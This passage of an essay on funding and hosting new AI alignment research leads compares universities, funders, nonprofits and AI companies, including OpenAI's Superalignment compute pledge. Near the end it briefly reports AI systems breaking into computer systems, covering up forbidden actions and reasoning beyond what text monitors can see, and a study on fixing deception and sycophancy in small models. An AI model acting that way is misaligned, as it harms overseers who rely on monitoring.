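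A new research lead could easily copy half of this arrangement. A professor who hires engineers through an outside charity has a secure job and can build a team quickly. Someone without a professorship could hire a team through the same charity, but would have no secure university job, and neither they nor the engineers could count on being employed beyond the grant's one or two years.

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs fund researchers whom a university already employs or is recruiting. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the scheme as part of the country's national AI strategy and counted 126 active chairs in 2024–25. The scheme covers all of AI, and only some of the 126 work on safety. A chair normally lasts five years and can be renewed. The holder normally has a faculty post at a Canadian university, so the university makes the long-term commitment and the chair adds money for a fixed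 period. If a chair lapses, the holder loses that money but keeps the job, roughly as an R00 holder does when the award ends.

In Germany, Maksym Andriushchenko leads an AI safety and alignment group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a specialist AI research institute rather than an ordinary university department. Such an institute can probably judge candidates mainly on their research, whereas a department also has to decide who will teach its courses. Bostrom complained to Ough that the Oxford philosophers saw a post as a teaching position to refill, perhaps 40 years later, with someone in the same subject. But teaching is also much of the reason universities can afford permanent jobs, because the need for it continues after a research grant ends. Anyone joining a specialist institute should ask who their legal employer would be and which budget would pay them after the institute's current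 funding runs out.

### What alignment funders ask of a host

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project with other funders. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

The Alignment Project requires the host to be a university, a registered nonprofit or a company. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the applicant needs authority to apply on the host's behalf and must supply the information for background checks. Successful applicants have two weeks to sign the funding agreement. The terms were standard and non-negotiable, according to the Project's application page as quoted in *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*. The guidance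 does not require the host to provide a job, start-up money or protected time.

According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the Project pays 100 per cent of eligible costs, including salaries, and expected the work to last four to six months. The average award is about £450,000, which is a lot to spend in six months, so some projects presumably run longer. Even so, a university is unlikely to create a permanent post for a grant on that timescale. The Project does not pay for training, because it expects teams to have the skills they need, or for setting up a new legal entity. The funding therefore suits people who already lead research and have a host.

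The Project does require hosts to have cash on hand, because it pays monthly in arrears once the host has reported on milestones, with an advance only in exceptional cases. A host spending £450,000 evenly over six months would have to find £75,000 before the first payment, and more if the report is late. A large university could easily cover this, but a small nonprofit might have to borrow. AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists the same payment terms for its Challenge Fund, which offers academic and nonprofit researchers up to £200,000 per project.

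Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic funder and member of the coalition, runs its own programme, the Science of Trustworthy AI. Its 2026 call, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, offered either up to $1 million or from $1 million to more than $5 million for projects lasting one to three years. Under the call, the lead investigator's institution is the host.

Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) rules out letters of support, so a department cannot strengthen an application by promising a post. Co-funding is not required, and junior faculty can apply if they show that they can deliver the project.

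| | R00 | Alignment Project | Schmidt Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job from the host | Tenure-track or equivalent | None stated | None stated |
| Start-up money | Comparable to other recent hires | None stated | No co-funding required |
| Protected research time | 75% for most holders | None stated | None stated |
| Host's overheads | Rate negotiated with government | 20% of labour costs, or a calculated sum | At most 10% of the award |
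| Length | Up to 3 years | 4–6 months expected | 1–3 years, funded a year at a time |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the R00 is a career award and the other two fund projects. If alignment funders want more research leads, as the field's hiring managers say they do, they will need to set conditions closer to the R00's or let universities decide whether to offer posts.

Schmidt Sciences' cap on overheads makes it less certain that a university will agree to host an alignment research lead. On a $1 million award, the host can receive at most $100,000. From the same total, it would receive $375,000 at a 60 per cent indirect cost rate and $200,000 under the ERC's formula. A university that earns less from alignment grants than from medical ones has less reason to create posts for alignment researchers. The same cap applies to projects that Schmidt Sciences funds through another call,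 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

Schmidt Sciences has a reasonable case for the cap, since more of each dollar goes to the research. It also gives the money as a gift, which it says usually means less paperwork for the university and the researcher.

The yearly payments are harder on a new lead. Schmidt Sciences funds longer projects as a series of one-year gifts, and says later years are not assured and depend on progress. A doctoral student needs several years of support, so the lead has to recruit with funding that may stop or find a department willing to cover the gap. Schmidt Sciences will pay several years up front for particular roles if a university must have the money before hiring, as French law can require. For other leads, a host's promise to keep paying a student if the grant ends early would be worth more than a second year of anticipated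 funding.

### Security, speed, compute and pay

People sometimes say that universities are too slow, have too little computing power and pay too little for alignment research. Universities do offer the best job security, but mainly to professors. FHI's researchers had short contracts, and CHAI's engineers worked for a charity. Strong protection for permanent staff may push research groups towards fixed-term contracts, as it did at FHI. A research lead with tenure is very well protected if a grant ends, but one without it may be no safer at a university than at a nonprofit.

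Universities are slow, though how slow depends on the department. The evidence from FHI and BERI comes from people with reasons to complain, and nobody seems to have timed the same grant or appointment at a university and at a nonprofit. Even so, one small charity made an average of 54 per cent of projects faster or easier, which suggests that much of the delay is avoidable.

Funders have started to supply compute. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing, credits for using AI models, and an expert researcher to discuss the work with the team. Schmidt Sciences offers advanced processors, software engineering support and credits with leading model developers. This support weakens the case against universities more than any change in the universities themselves, though researchers would get the same support at a nonprofit.

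But credits allow only ordinary use of a model, which is not enough for a researcher who needs to inspect the internals of the most advanced systems. The compute also lasts only as long as the grant. Some of the support comes from the companies whose systems the researchers study. OpenAI put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project, saying in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support approaches that people can pursue outside the leading labs. If a company withdraws its money after a lead publishes unwelcome results, a university post gives the lead some protection.

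Time may be as scarce as compute. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71 per cent of them in academia, about research with human participants. The main barriers were time, funding and access to participants, and many respondents also reported tensions with their mentors or institutions. The survey covers one kind of research and has no equally large comparison group from companies, so it cannot show that universities are worse. Still, a lead who studies how people respond to AI may need time, funding and access to participants from a host, as well as compute.

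Pay is the hardest part for an outside funder to change. FHI had donors willing to spend millions, but its new hires had to fit Oxford's pay scales. The Alignment Project covers the salaries a host actually pays, so at a university it normally funds people at university rates, well below what the leading AI companies offer. Some people will accept lower pay for the freedom, and FHI did recruit staff who could have earned far more elsewhere. A lead competing with those companies for an experienced engineer will find hiring harder, unless a body such as BERI employs the engineer on its own terms.

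## Can nonprofit research organisations take a university's place?

A nonprofit set up to do AI safety research can avoid most of what went wrong at FHI. It sets its own pay scales and doesn't need a philosophy faculty's approval to hire a computer scientist. But it has no tuition income to cover its costs when donations fall, so it cannot safely promise a research lead a job for longer than its donors have committed funding. The programmes open to new leads last between three months and two years.

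### Desks, stipends and staff posts

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses more than 25 organisations, is the closest thing AI safety has to a campus. It used to offer individual researchers a year-long paid Residency, but this no longer seems to be open to general applications. Constellation's *Programs* page does not list it, and its *Visiting Fellowship* page mentions only that the centre may arrange a paid residency for people who could not otherwise afford to come.

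The Visiting Fellowship covers housing, travel, meals and a desk for three to six months, but pays no stipend. Nobody can hold it for more than six months in any two years. It suits researchers who have a salary from elsewhere and want to meet collaborators.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* describes its other main scheme, which does pay people. Fellows receive $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for compute. At that rate, a year of compute for one person would cost about $180,000, more than the $166,000 that an R00 leaves for everything when the host's indirect cost rate is 50 per cent. The cohort that started in September 2026 finishes in February 2027.

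Astra is closer to the K99 than to the R00, because fellows work under a mentor and need no earlier experience in AI safety. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, host organisations pitch projects to the fellows, who then choose one with their mentors. A researcher who is ready to lead would be more useful to Astra as a mentor than as a fellow.

The offer closest to an independence fellowship is the MATS Residency, which opened for applications in August 2026 and is aimed at experienced researchers who want a high degree of independence. It takes up to 30 people a year on three tracks, and the first residents start in early 2027. The Bridge track is for established researchers moving into AI safety from other fields, and the Incubation track is for people founding an agenda or an organisation. The Anchor track is a two-year staff researcher post for people who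 want to develop their own agenda and do not want a PhD or postdoc.

Anchor applicants don't need peer-reviewed publications, but MATS asks for evidence that they have made progress on an open-ended problem. Confidential or unpublished work can count, which helps people leaving companies. NIH would probably consider some of these applicants too independent for a K99.

In *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, MATS promises residents compute, technical help, travel money and research management, and says they keep their intellectual ownership and autonomy. They work in blocks, though, and at the end of each one a panel of MATS staff and advisers reviews what they produced and what they plan next. Anchor residents who are making strong progress after 12 months get a fuller review to guide the second year.

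Afterwards, MATS offers four to eight weeks of transition support but no further job. An Anchor resident therefore has less security than an R00 holder, who has a tenure-track post when the independent phase begins.

The alternative is an ordinary job at a research nonprofit, where a good employee may be promoted to lead a team. Aryan Bhatt worked as an Astra fellow under Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, then joined Redwood and now runs a team there. This route has no fixed end date, and it lets an organisation watch someone work before putting them in charge. But the employer will probably expect the new lead's agenda to fit its own, which is a drawback for someone who wants to pursue an idea that the organisation's founders think is wrong.

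FAR.AI, another nonprofit in Berkeley, plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If each lead can supervise five people, 15 new researchers would need about three more leads. FAR.AI says its funding will help it attract people with "competitive, long-term positions", but the announcement does not specify how long the positions last or how much freedom they give researchers.

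### Founding an organisation

Researchers who cannot find a host can start their own organisation, which gives them full control over their research. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, through Astra. The scenario they started there became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, and they later co-founded the AI Futures Project.

Founders then have to supply everything a university would have given them, though incubators help with part of this. Constellation's Founders Residency will host three to six founding teams from 11 January to 2 July 2027. Up to four people from each team get desks, and Constellation provides a staff adviser, help with hiring, and introductions to funders. It takes no equity and provides no money or back-office services, although its earlier incubator came with four months of funding.

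Constellation expects most of the teams to have money already, and can introduce the others to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. If a founder gave one researcher Astra's stipend and compute budget, $250,000 would last less than 11 months, even with nothing spent on rent, insurance, an accountant or the founder's own salary. Most new founders would therefore need to raise money again within their first year, when they have little research to show.

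Catalyze Impact introduced eleven new organisations from a pilot incubator it ran in London in the winter of 2024/25. It reported that some had already received initial funding through its donor network, which implies that others had not. An incubator can improve a founder's chances of raising money, but it doesn't guarantee a salary.

| Offer | Length | What the host provides | What the researcher still has to find |
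|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation Visiting Fellowship | 3–6 months | Desk, housing, travel, meals | A salary |
| Astra | 5–6 months | Stipend, compute, a mentor | A job afterwards |
| MATS Residency, Anchor track | 2 years | Staff post, compute, technical help | A job afterwards |
| Constellation Founders Residency | 6 months | Desks, advice, introductions | All the money |

### Staff without doctoral students

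Much of the advantage of elite departments seems to come from the people in a professor's group, many of them doctoral students. A nonprofit cannot award doctorates, so its leads find junior researchers through short fellowships.

MATS now runs three fellowships a year. The autumn 2026 round lasted ten weeks and gave fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for compute, and free housing, meals and travel. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and roughly 80 per cent of those who applied in recent cohorts were accepted, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page. A lead could therefore work with a promising fellow for more than a year.

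The programme pays the fellow, so the lead mostly contributes time. Astra also gives each fellow a weekly meeting with a research manager, who can handle some problems that would otherwise go to the lead. This is a generous arrangement for a lead with no money to hire.

The obvious drawback is turnover. A lead who wants two junior researchers at all times, and gets each for six months, will need 20 people over five years, whereas two doctoral students might cover most of that period. If each newcomer takes a month to learn the group's code and methods, that uses a sixth of the group's junior labour. Projects also have to be small enough to finish before the junior researcher leaves, so the lead may avoid slow ones.

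A doctorate gives the student time to get a project wrong and try again, which is probably how many people acquire research taste. In short fellowships, the lead may have to make most of the research judgements on every project.

Nonprofit fellowships have one clear advantage for both sides, because a bad match ends quickly. A supervisor who chooses the wrong doctoral student may have to keep working with them for years. A nonprofit's research lead can treat a fellowship as a long trial, then offer the best fellow a job if there is money for a salary.

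Many fellows get offers elsewhere. Constellation says that more than 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the employers. MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Both organisations use these figures to help raise money, and neither compares its alumni with similar people who did not attend. High placement rates also mean that a new lead has to compete with companies for good fellows.

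New leads may struggle to get fellows, because programmes choose their mentors. Astra's mentors for empirical research come largely from established groups such as Redwood, Truthful AI and the AI companies. A new lead who joins one of these groups may find it easier to attract fellows than one who founds an unknown organisation.

### Runway and a small circle of funders

A nonprofit's promise of a job is limited by its runway, the time it can operate on the money it already has. FAR.AI announced in January 2026 that funders had committed more than $30 million to it during 2025. If a laboratory with 30 researchers costs $400,000 a year per researcher, including compute, support staff and offices, it would spend $12 million a year, and $30 million would last two and a half years. FAR.AI also plans to spend some of the money on workshops, fellowships and a new governance team.

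By that estimate, even a well-funded nonprofit could not cover the seven years of a full UKRI fellowship with the money it already has. Universities cannot do so either, but they can reasonably expect income from students to continue. A nonprofit has to persuade donors again every two or three years, and a new lead's salary depends on whether they agree.

Those donors are few, and one of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funds much of the field. In June 2023 it recommended $3 million for the building that Constellation runs, which people from roughly 20 organisations were using, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors on Astra's page, 13 work for Coefficient Giving. The same foundation could easily be funding a lead's salary, their office and the fellows they supervise. If it changed its priorities,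 the lead could lose all three at once.

A funder that knows the researchers can judge an unusual proposal quickly, without the 308 emails that one grant took at Oxford. But a research lead whose agenda doesn't appeal to Coefficient Giving has few other funders to try, whereas a researcher in Vienna whom the ERC rejects can usually apply to a national funder.

One answer to this is to have several funders, as FAR.AI does. Besides Coefficient Giving, its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund (which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI says that diverse funding will help it withstand changes in the funding environment.

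How much having five funders helps depends on how much each gives, which the announcement does not break down. If they give equal shares, losing one would cut the budget by a fifth, but if one gives 80 per cent, the other four could not keep the organisation near its present size without it. The five are not completely independent, since Open Philanthropy made a large grant to start CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Most of the rest of the money comes from technology fortunes or technology companies, so a bad year for the industry could affect several funders at once.

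A commitment is also less secure than cash. If a nonprofit hired a lead for three years on the basis of Schmidt Sciences' one-year gifts, it would take on part of the funder's risk.

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety researchers learned in November 2022 that a funder may be unable to keep its promises. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange led by Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched the FTX Future Fund that February to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and for a few months it was one of the largest and fastest funders in the field.

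When FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. People who had left jobs or hired staff because they had a signed grant learned that they would not receive the rest of the money.

Nonprofits could also lose grants they had already received. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators try to recover some payments the company made before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

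A large university can usually lose one donor and keep paying its professors, but a small nonprofit that loses its main funder might have to close. Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost FTX funding to apply to it for support, which rescued some projects but made the field more dependent on one foundation.

Cash from another source, already in the host's account, would have helped here. Funders choosing better researchers or hosts writing better contracts could not have prevented this. A lead weighing an offer from a nonprofit should ask how many months of salaries it could pay if its largest funder stopped giving tomorrow.

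### Anthropic's fortune

The next large source of money may be Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels. The company has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into its Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion, which Anthropic will match, at three to one for longer-serving staff. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

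Research nonprofits cannot budget for any of this yet. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable for giving money away. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and some will give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out. The founders may have to wait until late 2027 to release most of their shares. Their pledges are not legally binding, since Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

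It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reported that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare were hoping for a share. Anthropic's recent commitments include $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits.

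But if even 1 per cent of the employees' pledged stock went to alignment nonprofits, they would receive about $230 million before any match, more than seven times what FAR.AI raised in 2025. An endowment of that size, spending 4 per cent a year, would pay out $9.2 million annually, enough for 23 research leads with budgets of $400,000 each. Those posts would not depend on grant renewals, so a nonprofit could offer something very close to tenure.

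As with FTX, much of the expected charity depends on the value of one young company. Anthropic differs in that it is listed and publishes its accounts, and donors can sell their shares once the restrictions end. But the share price swung by more than $30 in its first three sessions, and a nonprofit that hired staff because it had been pledged shares would be exposed to every swing. The safest course is to hire after the shares have been sold.

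### How long should a promise last?

A nonprofit with enough money could commit to a research lead for five or seven years. People disagree about whether it should, because AI may change the work before the commitment ends.

MATS argues that researchers need time because problems such as overseeing systems that people can no longer review often take years of sustained effort. It also wants residents to take calculated risks without fear of unconventional results. Myers and Tham's survey of professors gives this some support, but longer grants encouraged risk-taking only among those who already had tenure. A two-year post with no position after it may not be long enough to encourage risk-taking.

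The case for shorter commitments starts with measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the length of task AI can complete, on METR's largely software-based tests, is doubling about every 3.6 months. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and a model counts as able to complete it if it succeeds half the time. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours.

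A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase each year. If that rate continued, by the end of 2028 models would be completing tasks that take a person 2,700 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. A five-year research plan written now would then have three years left.

This could be wrong if the measurements are off. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however the analysis was done.

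The other possibility is that real work is much harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's results with internal data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay the projected progress by about a year and a half. Naam says the gap is growing, which could make the delay far longer and would be a good reason to take five-year plans more seriously.

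Models are also weaker at choosing a research direction, the part of the job that defines a lead. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. They improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check a choice of research direction.

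The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this matters less than it seems, because AI has solved a famous mathematical problem without being able to ask deep questions, and machine learning rewards anyone who finds a recipe that works, whether or not they understand why. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. If he is right, a lead hired in 2027 for five years would have a very different job, or none, by the end.

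Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects a longer wait. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. He doubts that better AI can keep accelerating its own improvement if the supply of computing power and real-world data stays fixed. His median date for full automation is 2040, which would give a new lead time to finish a seven-year fellowship and hold a permanent post for several years. Kokotajlo, the other guest, thought the early scenario more likely than not.

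One alignment study has already provided a test of what might become outdated first. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them and building on each other's results. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method.

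The human proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus processors. The researchers were paid $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had one attempt and could not revise it, while each of the agents' winning scores was the best of roughly 150, which inflates it. The agents also needed benchmarks that people had chosen. Chen and colleagues picked faults that existing tests can measure and left out problems such as scalable oversight, where nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a solution works.

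So a five-year plan to reduce a measurable fault seems unwise, whichever forecast is right. A plan to work out how to measure something nobody can yet measure should stay useful for longer. Patel's argument is also weakest for that kind of work, because trial and error needs a way to recognise success.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the host guarantees the person's salary and leaves the plan open. HHMI does something like this with its seven-year terms. Guaranteeing too few years looks like a much worse mistake than guaranteeing too many. If Patel is right, a host that has promised a lead four years' pay may waste a year or two of it. If Erdil is right and the host offered only one year, the lead may have left for a company, and the field would lose a decade or more of that person's work.

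People with short AI timelines could object that money reserved for 2030 can't be spent in the years they think matter most. A $200,000 salary reserved for a fourth year could instead fund an Astra fellow and their compute for more than eight months in 2027. This is a fair objection to long guarantees, but a weaker one to moderate ones.

A rolling guarantee would suit both sides fairly well. The host would review the lead's work each year and, if satisfied, extend the contract so that two years of pay always remained. If not, the lead would have two years to finish and find another job. The host could commit compute one year at a time, since nobody knows how much a group will need in 2029 or what it will cost. For ten leads paid $200,000 a year each, the host would need a reserve of $4 million, about an eighth of what FAR.AI's funders committed in 2025. The reserve would have to be cash in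 the bank, because many of the grants lost in 2022 had also looked secure.

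## What can AI companies offer a new research lead?

AI companies can pay a research lead for several years without a donor's agreement. Needing that agreement is the main limit on nonprofits. The companies also own the most advanced models and employ the engineers who build them. But a company can change its plans at any time, and a research lead who works there has little right to object.

### Pay, compute and colleagues

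The clearest public pay figures come from temporary posts. In autumn 2026 Anthropic invited established technical leaders from other fields, such as professors and company founders, to apply for a Residency of up to six months. It pays $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or $175,000 to $250,000 for the full six months. An R00 pays at most $249,000 a year to cover all costs. Anthropic's advertisement *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers philosophers, economists, lawyers and similar experts $100,000 to $167,000 for four months.

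Permanent jobs may pay less than this, because they are more secure, or more once staff count their shares.

No company seems to publish how much compute a single safety team receives. Anthropic budgets about $15,000 of compute a month for each member of its Fellows programme, but Astra budgets the same amount, so a researcher can get that much without joining a company. Permanent staff can presumably use a good deal more.

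Close access to a new model is the hardest thing to get elsewhere. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, for example, can inspect the internal activity of the company's Claude models.

Companies can also build a team quickly. When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023, it brought in people from its existing alignment team and other parts of the company. The team had about 25 members when it ended, more than FHI employed in most of its years at Oxford.

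### Topic, publication, team and results

The ERC letter, in which a host guarantees a researcher's control over their project, is a useful standard for judging research lead jobs at AI companies. A company could make the same guarantees, so the comparison should be with the control its ordinary terms give a research lead.

A research lead at a company probably gives up the most freedom in choosing topics. Anthropic tells applicants that it works "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts", and that it values this over smaller, more specific puzzles. A lead can try to persuade colleagues to take up a new idea, but may not get to pursue one that the company considers minor. Residents have even less choice, because although Anthropic wants people who can frame a research agenda, it has them work on problems that its own researchers have outlined.

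Companies often want to check what their staff publish, and this can extend to personal writing. Before publishing *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post about moving to a job helping to design Claude's character, Carlsmith (2025) showed it to the communications staff of both organisations. Carlsmith said the post spoke for neither. There is no sign that anyone asked for changes, and companies are not unusual in this, since Open Philanthropy is a nonprofit. But an ERC grant holder would not expect to clear a blog post with the university's press office.

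OpenAI's terms for people who left were much more restrictive. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He said the company had never enforced it and was rewriting the paperwork.

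A new lead should ask for written publication terms before accepting a job, including who approves papers, how long they may take and on what grounds they can refuse. A company has fair reasons to hold back some safety research, such as a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards, but a review without a deadline can delay a paper indefinitely.

A company lead can usually help choose the team, but executives control the number of posts and can move people to other work. Like a company, an ERC host normally owns the results, but the grant holder can take the remaining money to a new host. A company lead who resigns loses the budget, the staff and access to unpublished models.

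Researchers can more easily take published work with them when they leave a company. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Kola Ayonrinde led the project as an Anthropic Fellow, and the team released the code and a public demonstration. Ayonrinde can therefore develop the method anywhere, but would need Anthropic's agreement to use it on Claude's internals.

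### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources to an alignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). The company said it had no way to control an AI system much smarter than people, and gave itself four years to find one. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of compute to scale up its work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, would lead the new team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

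OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The phrase "to date" fixed the pledge at a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. If its supply had then quadrupled, the pledge would have been 5 per cent of the total.

The pledge was also to the problem of superintelligence alignment rather than to one team. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its main bet on basic research but expected many other teams to contribute, so a generous reader could count those teams' compute towards the 20 per cent.

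Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised share. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra processors between reviews, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 per cent, which could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

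Under the last reading, a company could give the team very little in the first year without breaking its promise. OpenAI ended the team before anyone could find out whether it was following that reading.

The team produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

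In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work. Five sources said the team then had more trouble getting compute, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had been there from the start.

Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining members.

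Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike in a reply that said the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and emphasised rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn interpreted this as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment on the compute.

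The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. But six people agreed on the main point, and OpenAI could have answered them by publishing figures. OpenAI did keep doing alignment research. In its review of the field, Arb Research listed several OpenAI safety teams in 2025, including one called Alignment, but no named successor to Superalignment.

The remaining members seem to have kept their jobs but lost their project. An R00 holder, by contrast, has a secure post and can pursue their own agenda for as long as they can fund it.

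A clearer promise would have set an amount of compute for each quarter, as some NIH institutes require a department to state its start-up package in dollars. It would also have let someone outside the company check that the promise was kept. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The aim is to inform the public about the pace of AI development rather than to protect any team's budget, but the same evaluators could check a pledge like OpenAI's.

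### An open change of priorities

Companies also redirect safety research without breaking any promise. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially changed its focus over the past year. The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. It now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months.

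Lindsey gives two reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading its text may miss more of what it is doing. AI systems have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs people who can find out why. The team still does basic science and is also studying how models think at other levels of detail.

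This change is reasonable, and a university researcher might have made it too. But an ERC grant holder who disagreed could have continued with the original plan until the grant ran out. Someone at Anthropic who still believed in the full account would have to persuade the team, fit the work around its new priorities or leave.

Moving to a competitor might not have helped. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team could solve directly. When two of the largest employers in a small field make the same judgement, a lead who disagrees will probably need a university or a nonprofit.

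### Programmes for outsiders

Companies also support people they do not employ permanently. These are the main recent offers:

| Programme | Length | Money and compute | Model access | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | Monthly stipend, compute support | Credits for ordinary use, no internal systems | OpenAI lists priority areas |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Stipend, about $15,000 a month for compute | None stated | Mentors pitch projects, fellows choose |
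| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–$500,000 a year, compute budget | Anthropic's most advanced models | Anthropic researchers outline problems |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | 12 January to 8 May 2027 | $100,000–$167,000 in total | Advanced models and internal evaluation tools | A defined project matched to the fellow |

OpenAI (2026) describes its fellowship as a pilot to support independent safety and alignment research. Fellows can work remotely or from Constellation's offices in Berkeley, and OpenAI expects each to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. The timing proves little, since a fellowship takes longer than a few hours to design.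 But the fellowship could not replace an internal team, because fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

Anthropic's Fellows programme has a longer record. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, that over 65 per cent have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35 per cent of past fellows have joined the company full-time. It does not explain why the others have not published, but they may have unfinished projects or negative results.

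The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship offers better access but has a narrower purpose. Much of the work is testing and improving Claude's reasoning in the fellow's own field, so it is a better fit for a philosopher who wants to learn how models work than for one with an alignment agenda. Anthropic uses an outside firm as the legal employer and does not sponsor visas.

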